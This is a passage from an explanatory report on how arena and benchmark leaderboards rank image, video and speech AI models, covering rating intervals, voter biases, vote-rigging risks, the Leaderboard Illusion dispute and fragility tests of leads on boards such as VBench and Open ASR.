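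These figures are for votes between the two models. In practice, the models mostly face other opponents, so each rating has its own error and each model needs roughly twice as many votes. Ties and lopsided matches provide less information, so they increase the number of votes needed further.

### Intervals and shared ranks

A rating of 1,195 ± 9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1,186 to 1,204. The leaderboards use these intervals to determine which ranks are plausible for each model.

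In a video table from March 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google models first and second, at 1,381 ± 16 and 1,378 ± 14, and gave both a possible rank of 1 to 6. The possible ranks in the table are consistent with comparing the models' rating intervals. The first model's rating could be as low as 1,365, and five other models had intervals reaching above that, so it could rank as low as sixth. The seventh model, at 1,351 ± 11, could be rated no higher than 1,362. Only the top two models had intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank was third.

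This rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. Artificial Analysis simulates the whole leaderboard many times, letting every rating vary within its error, and reports the resulting range of ranks.

The intervals cover only random variation in which votes were collected. Artificial Analysis warns that its own may be slightly too narrow because it treats each vote as independent. An evaluator who dislikes cartoons will dislike them in every comparison, and one badly drawn hand can lose the same image many votes. More seriously, no interval accounts for errors from asking the wrong people or using the wrong prompts.

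### The leaders in late 2026

OpenAI leads both image boards. These were the top six in late September on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

| Model | Rating | Possible ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 ± 9 | 1–2 | 13,645 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,189 ± 9 | 1–2 | 13,000 |
| GPT Image 2 | 1,171 ± 9 | 3 | 15,249 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,153 ± 11 | 4–5 | 6,357 |
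| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,148 ± 10 | 4–5 | 8,564 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,124 ± 8 | 6 | 17,890 |

The lead over sixth-place Nano Banana 2 is 71 points, so people would still choose Nano Banana 2's picture about 40% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, is last of 165 models with a score of 455 and would win fewer than 2% of votes against Sunburst.

Arena's newest figures come from its art category, where on November 29 GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 1,422 and the newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst scored 1,418. The page gives no confidence intervals, but a four-point gap is too small to call a lead. Ranks also vary by category. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ranked ninth for art and eleventh overall, according to the weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

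For video, the latest Arena ratings with intervals are from early September, in Arena's *Text to video*.

| Developer | Rating | Possible ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,515 ± 15 | 1–5 | 1,777 |
| Google | 1,511 ± 10 | 1–5 | 21,934 |
| Alibaba (Wan 3.0) | 1,494 ± 19 | 1–7 | 1,167 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1,494 ± 17 | 1–7 | 1,290 |
| SpaceXAI | 1,491 ± 19 | 1–7 | 1,195 |
| ByteDance | 1,482 ± 12 | 3–9 | 4,066 |
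| ByteDance | 1,479 ± 8 | 3–9 | 52,864 |

Any of the top five models could have been the best. Wan 3.0 had just entered, and headlines put it in the top three based on 1,167 votes. IT之家 reported that by mid-November it was eighth, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5.

Utopai X, a model from a film company, ranked second on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video board at the end of September, with a score of 1,150, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. By November, a model with downloadable weights had reached the top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

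Ranks go out of date faster than ratings. An OpenAI video model was rated 1,367 in March, 1,368 in May and 1,367 in September, but its rank fell from fourth to eleventh over those six months because better models arrived. In the table that Arena (2026) published in May, a ByteDance model led with a rating of 1,457 ± 9, which would have placed it ninth in September.

Developers still advertise these ranks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) puts the rank in its headline and reports a 79-point gain over the previous version, which means people would prefer the new version in about 61% of votes between the two.

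### What voters reward

A voter can see at once that a picture is attractive, but checking it against a long prompt takes effort and sometimes knowledge that the voter doesn't have. For The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked four commercial video models for nine styles of dance. The 36 videos were convincingly lifelike, but none showed the dance in the prompt. A voter who didn't know the dance would have no reason to mark any of them down, and an arena vote between two of them would still produce a win or a tie.

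LMArena found a similar bias in its chatbot leaderboard. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), it adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, and some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell well down the ranking. Image ratings are harder to adjust this way because style is often part of what the user asked for.

Still, voters respond to more than visual polish. Artificial Analysis' board ranks the six image models that professional annotators rated for Qwen-Image-Bench in almost the same order as the annotators did, from GPT Image 2 at the top to Qwen-Image at the bottom. The only swap is between Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5, which are five points apart. The annotators judged how well the pictures matched their prompts, so quick votes and careful checking mostly agree on broad differences between models.

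It is harder to say whose taste the ratings represent. People who visit an AI comparison site for fun may have different tastes from art directors or shoppers. Artificial Analysis avoids self-selected visitors, but it doesn't state in its methodology how many evaluators it has, where they live or what they do for work. The image prompts are all in English.

Viewing time also limits what votes can measure. In eight seconds, these evaluators see most of a ten-second clip. But gen-ai.news puts standard clip lengths at 15 to 30 seconds by November, and votes cast after eight seconds of viewing can't reflect a later error, such as a character's clothes changing at second 20.

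The choice of prompts can also exaggerate differences between models. Artificial Analysis flags an image prompt for retirement if the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This makes each vote more informative but removes requests that all the models handle equally well. Suppose one model wins 60% of votes on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half. It wins 55% overall, which gives it a lead of 35 rating points. Dropping the second half doubles the lead to 70 points, although neither model has changed. A user with ordinary requests may notice much less difference than the ratings suggest.

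The task given to voters matters as well. LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) ranks video models by showing voters four clips and asking them to pick the best and the worst. In June, it ranked Kling v3 first and LTX-2 Fast second, while Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for video with sound ranked LTX-2 Fast 21st of 23. The two sites also differ in their voters, prompts and settings, so the voting method may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Whatever the cause, the rankings are far enough apart that at least one would badly mislead some readers.

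### Rigging the vote

Hiding the models' names protects an arena only if voters can't guess them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could identify the chatbot behind a reply more than 95% of the time. In a simulation of LMArena's chatbot board, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The study didn't cover images, but a generator with a recognizable look or a visible watermark would be at least as easy to identify.

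New models are the easiest to promote with fake votes because they have few real ones. If a video model has won 70% of its votes and has 1,777 in total, like Google's leader in September, about 75 fake wins would raise its rating by 10 points. With 52,864 votes, like one of ByteDance's models, it would need about 2,200. The attacker would also have to sit through many comparisons that don't include the model. Artificial Analysis' screened evaluators and hidden checks make this kind of attack much harder, but their effectiveness depends on the company choosing its evaluators well, which outsiders can't check.

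### The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also gain an advantage without fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena's chatbot ranking. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, whose own chatbots were on the board. The study covers about two million comparisons of 243 text models from January 2024 to April 2025, but no image or video generators.

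Singh and colleagues first criticized private testing. LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, and a developer could test several versions and publish only the best. The researchers collected comparisons from the site and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models.

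To show how this could inflate a score, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. A developer that reports only the higher rating benefits from luck when the copies are identical, and from a choice that rivals with fewer entries don't have when the versions differ.

The other complaint was about unequal access to data. Each comparison gives the developers of the competing models a real user's prompt and, potentially, a vote to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models together had received 29.7%. LMArena showed the big companies' models more often and retired open ones more readily. By their count, it had effectively stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had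 officially listed only 47 as retired.

They then tested how much arena data helps by training a small language model on mixtures with different shares of it. With no arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from arena prompts. With 70% arena data, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that private testing was open to all developers under a public policy, and that one company's choice to submit more models did not amount to unfair treatment. It argued that the public score belongs to the model people can use, and that new votes keep correcting that score after release. It called the paper's simulation of the benefit from private testing flawed, because picking the best of several models that really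 differ is not a statistical illusion. It also said that the paper undercounted open models, and that the 112% gain came from a test judged by a language model, not by human voters.

LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. If a company tested ten identical versions of a model, each with a rating accurate to ±15, the highest rating would be about 12 points too high on average, and new votes would gradually remove that advantage. LMArena's reply is weaker when the versions differ. If a company tries 27 versions and releases the one voters like best, the high rating will last, and it will partly reflect a search for what pleases arena voters. LMArena is also right that the training experiment didn't measure human votes, but the training doubled the win rate on arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, as one would expect from tuning to the test.

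The model that earned a score wasn't always the one people could use. Meta announced a second-place rating for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public later entered the leaderboard at about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had misread its policy, and changed the rules.

Private testing certainly happens with image and video models too. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image became famous in August 2025 under its LMArena code name, "nano-banana", before Google admitted to making it. Artificial Analysis also tests some models before release, and its methodology doesn't specify how many versions a developer may try.

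Votes are also spread unevenly across models on the image boards. In the table that Arena (2026) published in June, one Google model had 782,746 votes and one Recraft model had 2,509. Google's 8 of the 66 models account for about 30% of all model appearances. Much of this imbalance probably comes from age and popularity, since a model that has been on the board for a year collects more votes than a new one. The imbalance doesn't show that Arena favored Google, or that Google trained on the results.

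Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment with an image arena's data and human voters. The closest evidence comes from Ban and colleagues, who trained a generator mainly on predicted preferences. An AI judge rated it worse than the original. Changing an arena's prompts stops developers from memorizing them, but developers could still overfit to the evaluators' tastes and the types of request, which stay much the same. Artificial Analysis's argument that nobody can overfit to a changing set of prompts is therefore too strong.

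### What votes catch and what they miss

Human voters can notice faults that nobody thought to write a detector for, such as a dog with five legs, a smile that looks wrong or a door that opens into a wall. They can also judge that a slightly wrong color matters less than a melted hand. In videos with sound, they hear whether the footsteps match the feet, which most judge models do not assess. As generators improve, a fixed detector goes out of date, but people can still compare two very good pictures.

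A voter sees one output per model. Artificial Analysis generates a single image for each prompt, so a generator that draws the same face for every request for "a nurse" isn't penalized. A vote also doesn't show whether the model would succeed again. The test doesn't measure how well a model serves a designer who needs 20 usable variations, or one who can pick the best of 20.

Evaluators can only partly judge whether an output is faithful to its source. For videos that start from a picture, Artificial Analysis shows them the starting image beside the prompt, so they can see, for example, whether a coat has changed color. But without prior knowledge, they can't tell whether a generated street looks like the real one or whether the labels on a cell diagram are in the right places.

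Voters also don't see the requests a model refuses. Some video editing models reject clips with real people or copyrighted material. Artificial Analysis rates these models only on the prompts they completed and adds a note to their entries. A company that edits interviews could choose a highly rated model and find that it rejects the footage.

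## Which comparisons the numbers support

Readers usually assume that a higher-ranked model on a leaderboard is better in general. Oh checked how well the scores support that assumption on ten public leaderboards, including Open ASR, Open VLM and VBench. On each of these three, Oh compared all 190 pairs among the 20 models with the best average scores. The scores date from August to October 2025.

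### Three tests of a lead

In each pair, the model with the better average is the leader. Oh checks whether the leader's margin is large compared with how much that margin varies between tasks, whether the leader wins on most tasks, and whether it stays ahead when a few tasks are removed. Here are invented accuracy scores for three models.

| Task | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 72 | 60 | 61 |
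| Diagrams | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Photos | 79 | 80 | 82 |
| Documents | 73 | 75 | 76 |
| Maps | 64 | 65 | 66 |
| Average | 71.8 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

For the first test, subtract the rival's score from the leader's on every task. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}$$

P's differences from Q are 12, 1, −1, −2 and −1. Their mean is 1.8 and their standard deviation is 5.8, so d is 0.31, just above Oh's minimum of 0.2. But P wins only two of the five tasks, or 40%, and Oh requires more than 60%. P also fails the removal test. Oh counts a lead as unstable if removing 20% of the tasks or fewer reverses it, and removing the charts task, one of the five, puts Q ahead.

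R's average lead over Q is smaller, at 1.2 points, but R wins every task, so it stays ahead whichever tasks are removed. The lead's effect size is 2.7. The size of a lead in the average therefore doesn't show how dependable the lead is.

The fragility rate is the share of pairs in which the leader fails at least one test.

| | Open ASR | Open VLM | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used | 8 | 29 | 16 |
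| Effect size too small | 30.00% | 25.79% | 21.58% |
| Too few tasks won | 34.74% | 20.53% | 34.21% |
| Order reverses after few removals | 32.11% | 40.53% | 47.37% |
| Fragility rate | 45.79% | 42.11% | 53.68% |
| Statistically significant difference | 8.95% | 64.21% | 35.79% |

Oh's main finding is that, on average across the ten boards, more than half of comparisons between top models are fragile. The boards for tables of numerical data and time series raise that average. On Open ASR and Open VLM, a small majority of leads passed all three tests.

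Open ASR has eight test sets, so removing one takes away 12.5% of them, and removing two takes away 25%, which is over the limit. A lead on Open ASR is therefore unstable if removing a single test set can reverse it, which was true of 61 of the 190 pairs. The limit allows the removal of up to three of VBench's 16 dimensions and up to five of Open VLM's 29 tests. The rates help judge leads within a board, but they don't show which board is the most reliable.

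### Why so few speech results are significant

The last row of the table comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether luck could easily explain how consistently one model beats another. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that the leader lost. With eight tasks, the usual two-sided version gives a significant result only if that sum is 3 or less. The leader can therefore lose at most two tasks, and can lose two only if they have the smallest differences. With five tasks, R's lead over Q would not be significant even if R won all five.

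The same lead is easier to detect with more tasks. In a paired t-test, which is similar to the Wilcoxon test, a lead needs an effect size of about 0.84 to reach significance with eight tasks, 0.53 with 16 and 0.38 with 29. The average effect size on Open ASR was 0.40, which is far too small with eight test sets but would just reach significance with 29 if the lead held up across them.

The 8.95% therefore doesn't mean that the other 91% of pairs are equally good. The uncertainty is about whether one model's lead would carry over to other kinds of recording. The figure is little help in judging whether one model is better on a particular test set, where thousands of words may be enough to tell.

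A significant difference can still be fragile. Of the 190 pairs compared on Open VLM, 122 differed significantly and 80 were fragile, so at least 12 were both.

### Objections to the tests

Oh acknowledges that the thresholds are a choice. Requiring the leader to win more than 50% of tasks instead of 60% lowers VBench's fragility rate to 48.42% and Open VLM's to 40.53%. Open ASR's rate stays the same, because with eight test sets a leader needs five wins under either rule. Oh states that fragility stays above 50% on all ten boards under the most lenient settings. That can't be right, since four of the boards start below 50%.

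Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but argues that they don't justify calling a model the state of the art. "Ranks first on this benchmark" would be more accurate, preferably with the share of tasks the model won. A buyer whose mix of recordings resembles the test sets can reasonably use the average, while a company that transcribes only meetings should look at the meetings column.

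Low win rates can also come from a board's design. VBench scores both motion and stability, and models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, so a good model may lose on several dimensions. Oh's method can't tell whether a low win rate comes from this design or from a weak lead.

Oh's gap between first and second place on VBench matches the gap between the plain averages of the sixteen raw scores (79.01 and 77.88), not the gap between the official totals (88.26 and 87.41). The fragility rate of 53.68% therefore describes a ranking that VBench doesn't publish.

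The Open VLM figures are harder to trust. Oh reports a gap between the top two models of 1.9172, or 1.05% of the score, which implies an average of about 183. Percentages can't average 183, so some tests must have kept scales that run into the hundreds or thousands, and those tests would dominate the average. Leaders on Open VLM also won more tasks than leaders on Open ASR and VBench (75% against about 64%) but with a smaller average effect size (0.28 against 0.40), as one would expect if a few tests with huge scales outweighed the rest. The board's own average covers eight benchmarks on a common scale, and the fragility rate for that average could be quite different.

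In Oh's results for MMLU, the text benchmark, the fragility rate was 53.33% among the top 10 models and 20.45% among the top 60. This suggests that a model near the top of a board is usually better than one far below it, but that the order of the leaders is much less certain.

### The same models on different boards

Veo 3 is eighth in the default view of the July 2026 VBench table and first on VBench-2.0. Much of this difference arises because the two leaderboards list different models. Only one of the seven entries above Veo 3 on VBench, Vidu Q1, also appears on VBench-2.0. Among models whose videos the VBench team generated itself, Veo 3 is first on both.

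A comparison with human votes needs a table with model names. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's ratings from February 2026. The next table lists every model that seems to appear in the same version on at least two of the three boards.

| Model | VBench | VBench-2.0 | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, silent | 85.06 | 66.72 | 1,256 |
| Vidu Q1 | 87.41 | 62.70 | – |
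| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 83.31 | 60.20 | – |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | – | 59.81 | 1,192 |
| Kling 1.6 | 83.40 | 59.00 | – |
| Sora | 84.28 | 58.38 | 1,071 |
| Step-Video | 81.83 | 55.78 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.24 | 55.30 | – |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 82.17 | 53.35 | – |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 84.23 | – | 1,130 |
| LTX-2 | 79.35 | – | 1,110 |
| Mochi 1 | 80.13 | – | 999 |

Eight models are on both VBench and VBench-2.0, and their rankings on the two have a fairly strong correlation of 0.81. That figure depends on which HunyuanVideo entry is used. The table uses the one from December 2024. With the May 2025 entry, which scores only 0.19 points higher, the correlation falls to 0.64, which is too low to rule out chance with eight models. Several VBench totals are so close that tiny changes reorder them.

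Vidu Q1 scores 2.35 points higher than Veo 3 on VBench and 4.02 points lower on VBench-2.0. Both results can be correct because the two leaderboards measure different things. About half of Vidu Q1's VBench lead comes from dynamic degree, since 91.85% of its videos pass the motion test, compared with 72.43% of Veo 3's. VBench-2.0 has no such dimension. Veo 3's largest advantage on VBench-2.0 is in controllability. For example, it scores 45.89% on dynamic spatial relationship, compared with 15.46% for Vidu Q1.

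Five models appear on both VBench and Arena, and the rank correlation between the two leaderboards is 0.5. With five models, only perfect agreement would be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence either way. Most of the disagreement comes from LTX-2, which VBench tested without rewritten prompts. Excluding LTX-2 raises the correlation to 0.8, and the one remaining disagreement is over the order of Sora and Wan 2.2, whose VBench totals differ by 0.05. VBench-2.0 and Arena share only Veo 3, Seedance 1.0 Pro and Sora, and rank them in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

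Voters also respond to things that neither VBench version measures, such as sound. Arena rates Veo 3 at 1,256 without sound and 1,340 with it. The gap implies that people would choose the version with sound about 62% of the time.

Boards that both rely on votes can disagree too. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 narrowly led Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 on Arena, by 1,460 to 1,444 for videos made from text, while HappyHorse led three of four categories on Artificial Analysis. The Arena ratings were preliminary then, but by May Seedance led there by 22 points and the two models' intervals no longer overlapped.

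Two rankings can put models in the same order but differ on the size of the gap between them. Arena and a smaller study by Inbasekar and colleagues both rank Veo 3.1 Fast above Kling 2.6 Pro. Arena's ratings imply that voters would prefer Veo 70% of the time, while the smaller study's ratings imply 56%. Arena's entry for Veo has sound, which the smaller study didn't test, and the two also used different voters and prompts.

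The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks systems quite differently on different kinds of speech, even when the metric is the same. In the summary tables that Srivastav and colleagues published in March 2026, eleven systems have results for both short and long English recordings, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.49. Eleven systems also have results for both short English recordings and the five other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.20. The tables leave out many weaker systems, and including them would probably raise both figures. Still, among strong recognizers, rank on short English clips is a poor guide to rank on other material.

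### Missing models

A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. OpenAI's original Sora was 12th of 72 entries on VBench in July 2026, but 30th of 33 on Arena in February 2026. It had ranked 10th on Artificial Analysis in August 2025, according to The Information. Arena had added many newer models by 2026, and VBench had added few.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 23 video models with sound. VBench's table includes only one of them, LTX-2, along with older versions of some others. It lacks Seedance 2.0, HappyHorse, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, as well as several models that were near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August, including MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash. VBench-2.0 lacks them too.

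Arena's February text-to-video table has none of the seven entries ranked above Veo 3 on VBench, so nobody can use its votes to check whether people agree with VBench's top rankings. The lack of overlap also limits research such as *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, which could match only seven of its video models to VBench scores.

Open VLM's last published general ranking ends in September 2025, before any of the six highest vision-language entries in Arena's February table came out. Those six include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Arena's table doesn't include SenseNova-V6.5-Pro, which led the Open VLM ranking.

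The Open ASR Leaderboard is more current, but in March 2026 it covered commercial services from only seven companies. OpenAI was not one of them, so all eight OpenAI systems on the board must have been open models such as Whisper. A buyer could not have used the board to compare OpenAI's paid service with ElevenLabs'.

### What each scale allows

Word error rates can be compared as ratios if the recordings and scoring rules are the same. A rate of 5% means half as many errors as 10%. Averages over several test sets can be compared the same way, because each average is the error rate a model would have on a collection with equal numbers of words from each set. On short English clips in March, Cohere Transcribe averaged 5.42% and Whisper Large v3 averaged 7.44%, so Cohere would make 27% fewer errors on such a collection. This ratio doesn't apply to other audio. On long recordings, the two models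 scored 9.73% and 11.2%, a difference of 13%.

Ratios between VBench totals aren't meaningful, because the totals depend on limits and weights that the board's designers chose. A model with a total of 80 isn't twice as good as one with 40. If the designers had set the lower limit for motion smoothness at 90% instead of 70.60%, each raw point of smoothness would add 1.26 points to the total instead of 0.42 for the same videos.

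The weights can also change which model ranks higher. Sora's total of 84.28 is higher than Luma's 83.61 because VBench gives quality four times the weight of agreement with the prompt. With equal weights, Luma would lead by 83.82 to 82.43. A VBench total is therefore best for comparing models under VBench's weights, and readers who prefer other weights can recalculate it from the published scores.

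An arena rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the same table. In June, Artificial Analysis rated HappyHorse-1.0 at 1,211 on its board for video with sound and 1,357 on its board for silent video, but the boards have separate scales, so the two ratings cannot be compared directly. A reader can instead compare the model's lead over a particular rival on each board. It led LTX-2 Pro by 307 points with sound and 223 without, so its advantage was larger with sound.

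Leads in points can be compared across leaderboards only if a point means the same on both. In *T2AV-Compass*, Veo 3.1 is rated 2,607 and Wan 2.6 is rated 2,203. On the usual scale, a 405-point gap would mean Veo wins 91% of the time, but it won 76.5% of their direct comparisons. Another pair in the study shows a similar mismatch, so a point in the study probably represents about half as large a lead as a point on Arena. Artificial Analysis had the same two models 65 points apart in June, which implies a 59% win rate. The win rates of 76.5% and 59% can be compared instead of the point gaps, with allowance for different voters and prompts.

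### Why no score ranks a video model against a speech model

Leaderboard scores can't show whether AI is better at making video or at transcribing speech. Veo 3's VBench total is 85.06, and Cohere Transcribe's error rate of 5.42% can be converted to an accuracy of 94.58%. Both scores are out of 100, but the accuracy is based on a count of words, while the VBench total is a weighted mixture of detector outputs with chosen limits.

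Arena ratings are not comparable across media, even though the same formula produces them for every medium. Votes link video models to each other and speech models to each other, but no voter has ever compared a video with a voice recording. Adding 300 points to every video rating would therefore fit the votes exactly as well, so the gap between a video model and a speech model can take any value.

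OpenEnvision Lab applies one set of grades to five arenas, covering image generation, image editing, two kinds of video, and image understanding. It calls ratings of 1,250 or more "exceptional". In its tables, 13 of the 33 text-to-video models reach that level, and none of the 46 text-to-image models does. This doesn't show that video generators are better than image generators. The lab also names GPT Image 1.5 as an example of an exceptional model, although that model's image rating is 1,248.

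Ranks can't be compared directly across leaderboards either, because they depend on which models are listed. Third place among 23 recent video models is a different achievement from third place among 86 speech systems, some of them years old. Oh's fragility rate uses one definition for every medium, but it measures how secure the order on a leaderboard is, not how good the models are.

Comparing models from different media would require an outcome that both kinds of model affect. For example, a company could make two versions of a training video, spending the same budget on a better voice in one and better pictures in the other, then test which version employees learn more from. The result would apply to that company's videos, and none of these leaderboards could provide it.

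### Does rank predict usefulness?

No published study appears to have tested whether rank on any of these boards predicts how well a model does in real work, and the existing evidence is indirect. A study could test this by randomly assigning people models from different parts of a ranking and recording how many attempts they need, how long the work takes and how much of the output they keep.

Agreement between two tests of a single model is limited evidence that gains on one test lead to gains on the other, though developers sometimes treat it as enough. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) presents its model's first place on Arena in April as a sign that gains on ByteDance's own benchmark "translate directly into stronger human preference". The two results are consistent, but ByteDance designed one of the tests. Preference in short comparisons also differs from usefulness.

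Even a perfect ranking of people's preferences would often be wrong about an individual. In Inbasekar and colleagues' study, two people judging the same pair of videos agreed 66.9% of the time on average. If everyone sides with the majority equally often, they do so about 79% of the time, so predicting the majority's choice would still be wrong for about one person in five. Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement, since one annotator, a co-author of the study, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time.

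The Markup's dance test is the closest thing to a test of video models on a practical job. The reporters tried Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3, and none of the videos showed the requested dance, even when the prompt described the movements in detail. Arena's February ratings for these models, or their nearest listed versions, range from 1,198 for Hailuo to 1,370 for Veo, so voters would choose Veo over Hailuo about 73% of the time. Because all four models failed, the test can't show that the ranking is wrong, but a choreographer would have gained nothing by picking the highest-rated model.
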